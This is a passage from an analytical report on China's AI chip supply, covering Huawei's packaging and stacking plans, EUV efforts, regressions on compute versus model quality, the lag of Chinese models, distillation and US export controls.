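Even so, the machines arrived sooner than some forecasters expected. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted commercial-scale Chinese production in the mid-2030s, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Five machines a year is not commercial scale, so the forecast could still be right. If the machines work, they will help SMIC make more of its current chips and protect it against tighter export rules, but they won't let it print denser chips.

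### Larger packages

Huawei's quickest way to make faster chips is to put more silicon in each package. It plans to double performance with each of the next two generations, which would make the Ascend 970 four times as fast as the 950. Epoch AI expects N+4 to increase density by only 20%, so the remaining factor of about 3.3 would have to come mainly from larger dies or more dies per package.

Using several small dies wastes less silicon than using a few large ones, because the manufacturer can test each die and package only those that work. China also has experienced packaging companies, such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. But packaging losses rise with the number of parts, and data moves more slowly between dies than within one.

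In September 2026, Huawei moved the planned launch of the Ascend 960's training version from the last quarter of 2027 to the first quarter of that year. That is the earliest its AI chips could benefit from larger packages, but Nvidia can use larger packages too. TSMC plans packages with 5.5 times the area of the largest possible die in 2026, 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028.

### Linking thousands of chips

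To make up for its weaker chips, Huawei already links more of them together than Nvidia does. Its next system was due in the last quarter of 2026. The table, based on Epoch AI's figures, shows how many chips share each system's fastest network and how much data each chip can send.

| System | Chips | Data sent per chip, per second | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 terabytes | Shipping |
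| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 terabytes | Second half of 2026 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 terabytes | Shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 terabyte | Late 2026 |
| Nvidia NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 576 | 1.8 terabytes | 2028 |

In an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot do this with 8,192 chips, so it groups them into racks of 64 chips, pods of 16 racks and a system of eight pods. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but data for a distant chip has to pass through shared connections that may be congested. The 1.0 terabyte in the table is the amount each chip can send into the network, and less may reach the other end of the system.

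How much this matters depends on the AI model. Many recent models consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Huawei can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip stores and runs fewer of them. The chips then exchange many messages, but most are tiny, so slower connections do less harm. Google also links 9,216 of its own AI chips in one system, which shows that large systems can work well even for a company with access to TSMC.

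Systems with more chips break down more often. If each chip failed once every five years on average (an assumption for illustration), a rack of 72 would have a failure about every 25 days, and a system of 8,192 about every five hours. The software has to work around each failure without losing the calculation.

Linking chips into large systems can help a Chinese developer gather enough compute to train a frontier model, but it doesn't increase China's total. On paper, 8,192 Ascend 950s have about as much computing power as 4,200 H100s, or 15 racks of the chips that Nvidia is making in 2026. Sugon, a Chinese computer maker, opened a cluster in July 2026 that it says can hold more than 100,000 Chinese AI chips. Each cluster of that size would use about a fifteenth of the 1.5 million chips that Huawei is expected to make this year.

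### Stacked logic

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack one logic die on another and split circuits between them, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Stacking fits almost twice as many transistors into the same area. Signals can also take a short path between the dies instead of a long one across a single die, which saves time and energy. For its first folded phone chip, in 2026, Huawei reports 54% higher density, 41% lower power use and a 13% higher top speed.

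AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. If the factory bonds whole wafers together, it cannot leave out the bad dies, and a stack works only if both of its dies do. At the defect rate used above, both dies work in 49% of stacks of phone dies, 12% of stacks of Ascend 950 dies and less than 2% of stacks of the largest dies. The factory can avoid this loss by testing the dies and bonding the good ones one at a time, but it must then position each one with extreme precision. Stacked AI chips are also harder to cool, because an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, compared with about 10 for a phone chip, and the heat from one layer has to escape through the other.

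Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in three more generations of phone chips before first using it in an AI chip, the Ascend 990, in 2030. It can buy most of the bonding machines it needs abroad, because export controls do not cover them. Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, earned 45% of its revenue in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year. Epoch AI considers this a noisy signal, since other Chinese companies also use bonding machines.

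Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Ahmad and Wagner object that Huawei counts the transistors in all layers, whereas foundries count only one layer. By Huawei's method, AMD's MI450X, which has two layers of logic made by TSMC, already reaches 460 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026, compared with Huawei's 2031 target of 295 million. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia to stack much denser dies in 2028.

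Stacking does not increase the number of transistors that SMIC can print. A chip with two layers uses twice as much silicon, so LogicFolding would make each chip better but reduce how many SMIC can make.

### A Chinese EUV machine

With its own EUV machine, China could print denser chips in fewer steps. Scientists in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Former ASML engineers helped build it, and some of its parts came from old ASML machines. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

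EUV light is hard to produce and to direct. ASML's machines fire lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, which heats the tin to about 200,000 degrees Celsius and makes it give off the light. Lenses would absorb the light, so the machine has to focus it with extremely smooth mirrors. The German company Zeiss takes months to make each of ASML's mirrors. Reuters' sources named the optics as the main reason the prototype lagged behind.

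In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, presented a 15-watt EUV light source and said that 90% of its parts were Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts mass production three to five years away. ASML's commercial machines need around 250 watts or more. At 15 watts, each exposure would take more than 16 times as long, so a fab could process very few wafers.

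*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, thinks China may publicise prototypes to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. Another Korean professor, Kim Hyung-joon, notes that publicity also attracts funding. These motives fit the start-up's announcement better than the Shenzhen prototype, which the government kept secret.

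ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercially available chips in 2019. China can move faster because it knows the method works and can study existing machines. If it took half as long, it would reach the same point in about 2034. A working chip in 2028 or 2030 would be an important step, but years could still pass before EUV added much to China's output.

### Whether chips can catch up before lithography

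Some analysts think China could close the gap in advanced chips without solving lithography first. Yu takes this view in *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES that describes a near-frenzied expansion of Chinese chip factories. Li's *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (2026), also in DIGITIMES, includes a forecast that China will be 66% self-sufficient in advanced chips by 2035. Chinese industry observers quoted by Ma expect much greater breakthroughs within three years, as design, equipment, packaging and materials improve together.

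Hsiao (2026) is more sceptical in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, also written for DIGITIMES. He accepts that Chinese foundries can fill their factories and make money from older kinds of chip, mostly by selling to Chinese customers. But he sees no sign that they have closed the gap in lithography, precision measuring equipment or the most advanced processes. Even Zhang, in the upbeat Global Times article, names HBM, advanced packaging and manufacturing capacity as limits on Chinese output.

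The two sides partly mean different things by the gap, which can refer to China's self-sufficiency or to how far its chips trail TSMC's. Self-sufficiency is the share of China's own demand that its factories can meet. It could rise to 66% without EUV, through more N+3 and N+4 production lines, more HBM and larger packages, even as the chips fell further behind TSMC's. SMIC's expected slip from five years behind in density to eight suggests this is the more likely course. Ahmad and Wagner think such chips could still matter strategically if they are good enough for phones, running AI models and uses where China does not trust foreign suppliers.

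## Statistical studies: how far computing power explains which AI models lead

China makes far fewer AI chips than the United States and Taiwan, and its chips are weaker, yet its best AI models trail the best American ones by only months. If a model's quality depends mainly on the compute used to train it, a roughly 25-fold gap in chip output should put China further behind.

### Compute and test scores

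*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by the MIT researchers Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), examines whether the leading developers are ahead because they use more compute or because they have methods that nobody else has. It compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The researchers measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They calculated training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data.

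They then fitted a regression, an equation that splits the differences between scores into several parts:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is a model's score, corrected for lucky guesses, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The period term covers progress that all developers share. The developer term is the "secret sauce", a company's lasting advantage in getting good results from a given amount of compute. The remainder covers what is specific to each model.

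Mertens and colleagues estimate b at 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, and twenty-five times as much multiplies them by 3. If one side's model scored 85%, an equally skilled rival with one twenty-fifth of the compute would score about 65%.

The best model in the first year of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%. The best in the last nine months was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. The table shows how much of this improvement each part of the equation accounts for.

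| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 |
| **Total (differs from the sum because of rounding)** | **+2.5** |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2. Its score was higher, but by less than the extra compute alone would have produced, because GPT-4.5 was relatively inefficient for an OpenAI model. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, and they put the share at the frontier at 80 to 90%. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

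Compute matters less away from the frontier. It explains only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among those of ten major developers. Small models also improved quickly without more compute. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on the test fell 50-fold over the period. Shared progress and the developers' own methods contributed about equally to this fall. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

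The regression does not clearly show that either country's developers are more efficient. Its central estimates put DeepSeek at 2.3 times the efficiency of small developers, Alibaba's Qwen team at about 7 times and OpenAI at about 10 times. But the figures for DeepSeek and OpenAI are so uncertain that each may have no advantage over small developers.

### What the regressions cannot settle

The share attributed to compute depends on which models one uses to estimate b. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, b is only 0.47. With that value, the extra compute in GPT-4.5 would account for about two thirds of its improvement over Llama 2 instead of all of it.

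Companies such as OpenAI do not publish their training compute, so for 16 models Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI. They found the same pattern without these models, but the excluded models include many of the best ones. The sample is also less varied than its size implies, because 770 of the models are versions of 211 underlying ones.

Another problem is that the researchers observed models that companies chose to build. A laboratory with talented staff attracts investors and spends their money on chips. Its models then benefit from both more compute and better design, and the estimated effect of compute may include some of the effect of the staff's work. The developer term corrects for this only if a laboratory's skill stays constant.

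Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they lacked data on the compute used for that work. With these models included, training compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. The leading models of 2026 are all reasoning models.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested whether compute predicts how well later models will do. Using scores from about 7,000 models on six tests, they estimated a ceiling that only the best 2% of models exceed at each amount of training compute. They fitted the ceiling to models from one period and compared it with the scores of models from the next. On four of the tests, the share of new models above the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of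 the expected 2%. On a hard maths test, newer models kept exceeding the old ceiling with the same compute.

A developer short of compute can therefore catch up much more easily in some subjects than in others by improving its methods. But the two studies rely heavily on the same public leaderboard of downloadable models, so they are not independent. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a new kind of training method could raise the ceiling in every subject.

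### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts usually measure the lag by taking a new Chinese model and finding the first American model that performed as well. Many compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. The two comparisons overlap because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model matched American models that were only two months old.

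Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives 2 to 3.5 months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest figure, using a different Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, and the best closed model scored 368. A closed model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier.

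*How far behind are open models?* shows that the estimated lag of open models depends on the tests used. Its comparison of 17 tests puts them 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tests chosen by CAISI | 8 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tests chosen by DeepSeek | 2 |
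| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed, private tests | 8–10 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed, public tests | 4–6 |
| Mozilla | Open and closed, length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, combined index | 4 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, combined index | 3 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Open and closed, combined index | 2–3.5 |

A developer's measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it, and the lag then grew by one day every day. A developer that releases a model every six months is therefore, on average, three months further behind than it is on its release days.

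A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI gives every model an ability score and every task a difficulty score, and the difference between the two determines the model's chance of success. Each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

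### The lag that compute alone would produce

A simple formula gives the lag to expect from a shortage of compute. Suppose a leader needs an amount of compute C to reach some result, and the follower has C/R. If better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of g each year, the follower can reach the same result once g^t equals R. The lag in years is therefore

t = ln R / ln g

With R = 25 and g = 3, the lag is about 2.9 years. With g = 13, it is about 1.3 years.

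The value of 3 is close to the estimate by Mertens and colleagues that shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. Nearly all of this reduction came in the first half of the period, and their regression shows no further shared progress in the second half. If g fell close to 1, the lag would become extremely long.

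The value of 13 comes from a September 2026 Epoch AI estimate about the cost of getting a given test score from a finished model. That cost falls partly because chips get cheaper and models get smaller, and developers sometimes spend more on training a small model to make it cheaper to run. The figure is therefore probably too high for training.

The right value of R is also uncertain. It should compare single developers' largest training efforts, not the two countries' chip output. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. However, larger Chinese technology companies, such as Alibaba or ByteDance, may be closer to the American developers.

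The formula also keeps the follower's compute fixed, although Chinese developers keep adding chips. If the follower's compute grows by a factor of h each year, the lag shortens to ln R / (ln g + ln h). The table shows the lag in months if the follower's compute stays constant and if it doubles every year.

| Leader's compute advantage (R) | g = 3, constant | g = 3, doubling | g = 13, constant | g = 13, doubling |
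|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 35 | 22 | 15 | 12 |
| 10 | 25 | 15 | 11 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Even with a tenfold advantage and doubling compute, the formula gives a lag of 15 months at the more realistic value of g. The measured lags are between 2 and 10 months.

### Copying methods and copying answers

Published methods may partly explain the shorter lag. But American developers and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek can read each other's research, and Epoch AI sees little reason to think that this exchange favors the side with less compute. The lag formula already assumes that the follower benefits from every general improvement in efficiency.

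Copying helps the follower more when the leader makes a single large breakthrough. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, is the best example. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with about a tenth of o1's compute, though the figure for o1 is a rough guess. By Raschka's count, R1 appeared 130 days after the first closed model with the same score. With R = 10, the formula gives a 130-day lag only if the compute needed falls more than 600-fold a year. DeepSeek probably saved a great deal by knowing that OpenAI's approach worked.

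Developers still need to run experiments even when they know what works. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for the final training of their models.

A follower can also use the leader's models through distillation, which means training its own model on many answers generated by a stronger one. Chinese developers do this with American models, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. Distillation is legal in itself and common in other countries too.

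Experiments with DeepSeek's R1 show the strength and limits of distillation. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table compares their results on MATH, a set of maths problems, and GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
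| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model almost matched R1 in maths but fell far behind in science. Epoch AI calculates that, without distillation, the models would have needed several times as much training compute to reach their GPQA scores and at least a hundred times as much to reach their MATH scores. For models that must do well on a wide range of tasks, Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold but less than tenfold. If g is 3 and the follower's compute doubles every year, reducing the effective gap from 10 to 3 in the lag formula shortens the lag from 15 months to 7.

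Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But to reason across many kinds of task, a model usually also needs training by trial and error, which takes additional compute. Distillation also requires a stronger model to learn from, so it helps a developer catch up much more than overtake.

American politicians give distillation more weight. In a joint November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI did not release its next flagship model in November as planned, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. This supports the view that distillation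 matters, but the evidence comes from one anonymous source and concerns one delayed model.

### Foreign chips, easier tests and unreleased models

Chinese developers have also trained on far more compute than Chinese factories supply. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The first Chinese model reportedly trained entirely on domestic chips appeared only in January 2024. Huawei's output is therefore a poor measure of the compute used to train the Chinese models that closely follow American ones.

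Chinese developers also get computing power by renting chips abroad. The Business Times reports that Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects that interval to stretch to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas compute. If each new model still matched the American frontier as closely on its release day, a one-year interval would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag. With less compute, the models would probably also be weaker.

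The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that American restrictions on rented chips and the companies' measures against distillation both tightened in late 2026. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

The lag looks short partly because of the tests used to measure it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index used in *How far behind is open-source AI?* but eight months behind according to CAISI. On three maths competitions in CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek scored 96 or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100%, which left little room to show a difference. On a non-public programming test, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%.

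Hacking ability shows a similar gap. A British and American government assessment scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). But Raschka puts the same model only 95 days behind on general ability.

Developers may train for well-known tests, and distillation may be better at transferring the skills those tests measure than other skills. CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two competitors, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check for errors. The independent comparison of private and public tests also found a difference of about four months.

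American laboratories may be further ahead than their public models indicate because, as Raschka notes, they may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If an American company used a model internally for three months before release and its Chinese rival released immediately, a measured lag of four months would mean an actual lag of seven. Chinese companies can hold models back too, so the correction depends on the difference between the two delays, which outsiders can't measure.

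These explanations resolve much of the puzzle. With an effective gap of 3, the formula gives a lag of 7 months, close to the 8 to 10 months measured on private tests. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the lags in the table range from 4 months to almost 3 years depending on the values one chooses. Epoch AI thinks the capability gap has stayed fairly stable because the overall compute gap between the two countries' developers has changed little. It expects the lag to last another two or three years.

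tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, separate the capabilities that Chinese developers build with their own compute, talent and data from those they derive from the United States. They ask what would happen to the gap if American developers slowed down. A developer that mainly copies would soon run out of things to copy, while one with strong methods and enough chips of its own could continue and take the lead.

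### Training a model and serving its users

A chip shortage should reduce the number of people who can use a model much more than it reduces the model's best test score. According to the main regression, 25 times as much compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by only 3, but that much extra compute lets a company generate 25 times as many answers from the same model.

*China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions in July 2026, three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. The company had trained a model about three months behind the frontier but could not serve everyone who wanted to pay for it.

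Moonshot's difficulties alone do not prove a national shortage. Demand for a popular new model can overwhelm an American company too, and Alibaba has far more data centers. But Huawei's recent price increase also suggests that Chinese demand for chips exceeds supply.

Chinese developers partly avoid the problem by saving their best chips for training. Blablová and Rahman found that many trained models on Nvidia chips and ran the finished models on Huawei's. This protects the quality of new models, but the models people use then run on slower chips.

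Moonshot also planned to publish Kimi K3's weights so that other companies could run the model on their own chips. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy. A Chinese model can therefore have many users even if China lacks the chips to serve them, so usage figures are a poor measure of Chinese computing capacity.

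More efficient models can do more work with a limited supply of chips. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. These savings are much too small to offset a 25-fold difference in chips, and they are based on the prices developers charge, which may not reflect how much compute the models use.

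The capacity to run models may come to affect which side has the best model, because AI systems now do some of the research. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged the gains from using AI in research to be noticeable but not decisive, and expected them to grow over the next few years. A developer that has to turn away subscribers would also have fewer chips for running AI systems that do research, so its models could fall further behind even if the compute gap stayed the same.

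## Export controls as a test of the claim

A lead in chip production matters less if a rival can buy the chips. Since 2019 the United States and its allies have tried to prevent this with export controls, which require a licence to sell or transfer certain goods or technology abroad. Each new rule cut off part of China's supply on a known date, so researchers can compare the periods before and after it. If chips decide who leads in AI, Chinese developers should have fallen further behind after each rule.

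The export controls are an imperfect experiment because the US government did not choose its targets at random. It restricted the goods that China was least able to make, and it added rules when Chinese companies found other sources. Those companies also stockpiled supplies because they expected further rules.

### What the United States restricted

The first controls covered one kind of machine and then one company. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China. In 2020 the United States stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei. US rules issued in October 2022 applied to all of China, and later rules mostly closed gaps in earlier ones.

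| Date | New restriction | What Chinese companies could still get |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | EUV machines | Older lithography machines |
| May 2020 | Foreign foundries making chips for Huawei | Foundry services for other Chinese designers |
| October 2022 | AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 of 2020, and equipment for advanced fabs | The H800, with slower links between chips; HBM |
| October 2023 | The H800 and similar chips | The much weaker H20; HBM; rented chips |
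| December 2024 | HBM sold separately, and more chipmaking equipment | The H20; HBM bought earlier; rented chips |
| January 2025 | Most foreign-made logic chips at 16 nm and below | Chips that a foundry or approved packaging company certified as having fewer than 30 billion transistors |
| April 2025 | The H20 | Rented chips |
| November 2026 | Large amounts of rented computing power, and certification by foundries and packaging companies | Small amounts of rented computing power; goods with a licence |

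The H800 shows how much such gaps mattered. The October 2022 rule applied only to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the H800's links to other chips and left its processor almost unchanged. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s. The models' success in early 2025 therefore does not show that a developer can do without advanced American chips.

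The United States has also loosened its controls at times. It allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, but the Chinese government then blocked imports of the chip. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, which McGuire calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export to China.

The November 2026 rule is the first to target rented chips directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. Suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*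 (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 counts as 1,979 × 8, or 15,832 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over several sites.

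The same rule requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes a further exemption for the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

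The change for foundries affects many chips that have little to do with AI. Zheng (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer, explains that Chinese designers of phone, car and network chips relied on a foundry's transistor count to have their products made abroad. They now need a licence or an advance ruling from the US government that the chip is not restricted.

### Supply that continued despite the controls

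China kept receiving foreign parts after the dates in the table. Huawei obtained its nearly three million TSMC logic dies through an intermediary in 2023 and 2024, years after the rule on its foundries. Those dies were enough to make Ascend 910Cs totaling about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire production in 2026.

Chinese companies also bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 rule took effect. Epoch AI estimates that this was enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Huawei's output rose sharply in 2025, the first year of the HBM ban, because the company was using up its stockpile. Anyone comparing 2024 with 2025 would wrongly conclude that the ban had no effect, or even that it helped Huawei. The stockpile should run out in 2026, so the ban's full effect may not appear until 2027.

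Smuggling is much harder to measure. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Such estimates rely on press reports, court cases and offers from resellers, which cover an unknown share of the trade.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows why smuggling is hard to identify. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Singapore has looked into whether someone falsely declared the destination of servers sent to Malaysia, and Malaysia is checking whether chips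 were re-exported. But Megaspeed rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, so large chip purchases are not by themselves evidence of smuggling.

McGuire wrote in December 2025 that the rules allowed Chinese companies to rent American chips but not to own them. Zheng reports that the training clusters large Chinese companies have built or planned abroad approach 100,000 chips, mainly Nvidia's B200. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers, so 100,000 of them would have about a quarter of the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. Some companies have paused or changed these projects since the new rule.

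The table puts these sources on the same scale. The amounts are for different years, and the smuggling figure is calculated as if every chip were as fast as an H100.

| Source of computing power for China | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Logic dies from TSMC, 2023–2024 | 1.1 million |
| Legal H20 imports, 2024 | Less than 170,000 |
| Smuggled chips, 2024, central estimate | 140,000 |
| Chips rented abroad, built or planned by late 2026 | 230,000 |
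| Huawei's production, 2026 | 880,000 |
| Three million H200s, as in McGuire's scenario for 2026 | 3 million |

McGuire's scenario probably did not come true. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a June forecast by TrendForce that foreign suppliers would have 21% of China's AI server market in 2026. If that share is measured in chips and foreign companies sold three million, Chinese companies would have to supply more than 11 million, several times the most generous estimates.

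### Shortages at Chinese developers

DeepSeek has repeatedly described access to compute as its biggest constraint, most clearly in a December 2025 technical paper that McGuire cites. A developer might say this to excuse a weak model, but DeepSeek's prices also suggest a compute shortage. When it launched V4 in April 2026, it charged up to 12 times as much for the Pro version as for the smaller Flash version, and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Geo News (2026).

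V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each piece of text and Flash uses 13 billion, so Pro needs roughly four times as much calculation. The ratio between their prices was about three times larger than that. Pro also needs more memory, which may explain part of the gap. DeepSeek expected to cut Pro's price sharply once Huawei delivered large numbers of Ascend 950 systems in the second half of the year.

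DeepSeek had already tried to replace Nvidia's chips in training. After it released R1 in January 2025, Chinese regulators encouraged it to use Huawei's chips for the next model, R2. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, which summarises reporting by the Financial Times, the chips caused persistent problems, and DeepSeek could not complete a training run even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training, used Huawei's to run finished models, and missed a planned launch in May. The account relies on anonymous sources, three of them according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025).

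### Huawei's software

Software was part of the problem. Programmers write most AI software for CUDA, the set of tools that comes with Nvidia's chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, translates a model's calculations into instructions for Ascend chips. If CANN has no efficient instructions for some step, the model runs slowly or not at all.

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes what it took to run two large models on a machine with 16 Huawei Ascend 910 chips. One model graded the answers of twenty other models, and the other answered questions about images. Yu had to make twelve changes to the code that connects Huawei's chips to a popular program for running models. One error silently corrupted the output when the model's layers were on different groups of chips. Under sustained load, some chips reported faults that stopped the program.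 Yu also turned off several features meant to increase speed because they gave wrong results or were unstable.

Both models eventually worked correctly, and the image model scored at least as well as a reference version. Yu's study covers only one machine, includes no controlled comparison with Nvidia chips, and concerns running models rather than training them. Training is usually more demanding because thousands of chips must work together for weeks.

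Export controls also do less to preserve Huawei's disadvantage in software than its other disadvantages. Epoch AI describes a feedback loop that helped Nvidia, in which leading developers pushed its chips to their limits and Nvidia learned from their complaints what to fix. Controls may start the same loop at Huawei by giving Chinese developers a reason to use its chips. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* reports that DeepSeek now helps Huawei design future chips. Epoch AI thinks the loop has barely begun, because Huawei's CANN is still years behind Nvidia's CUDA and Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

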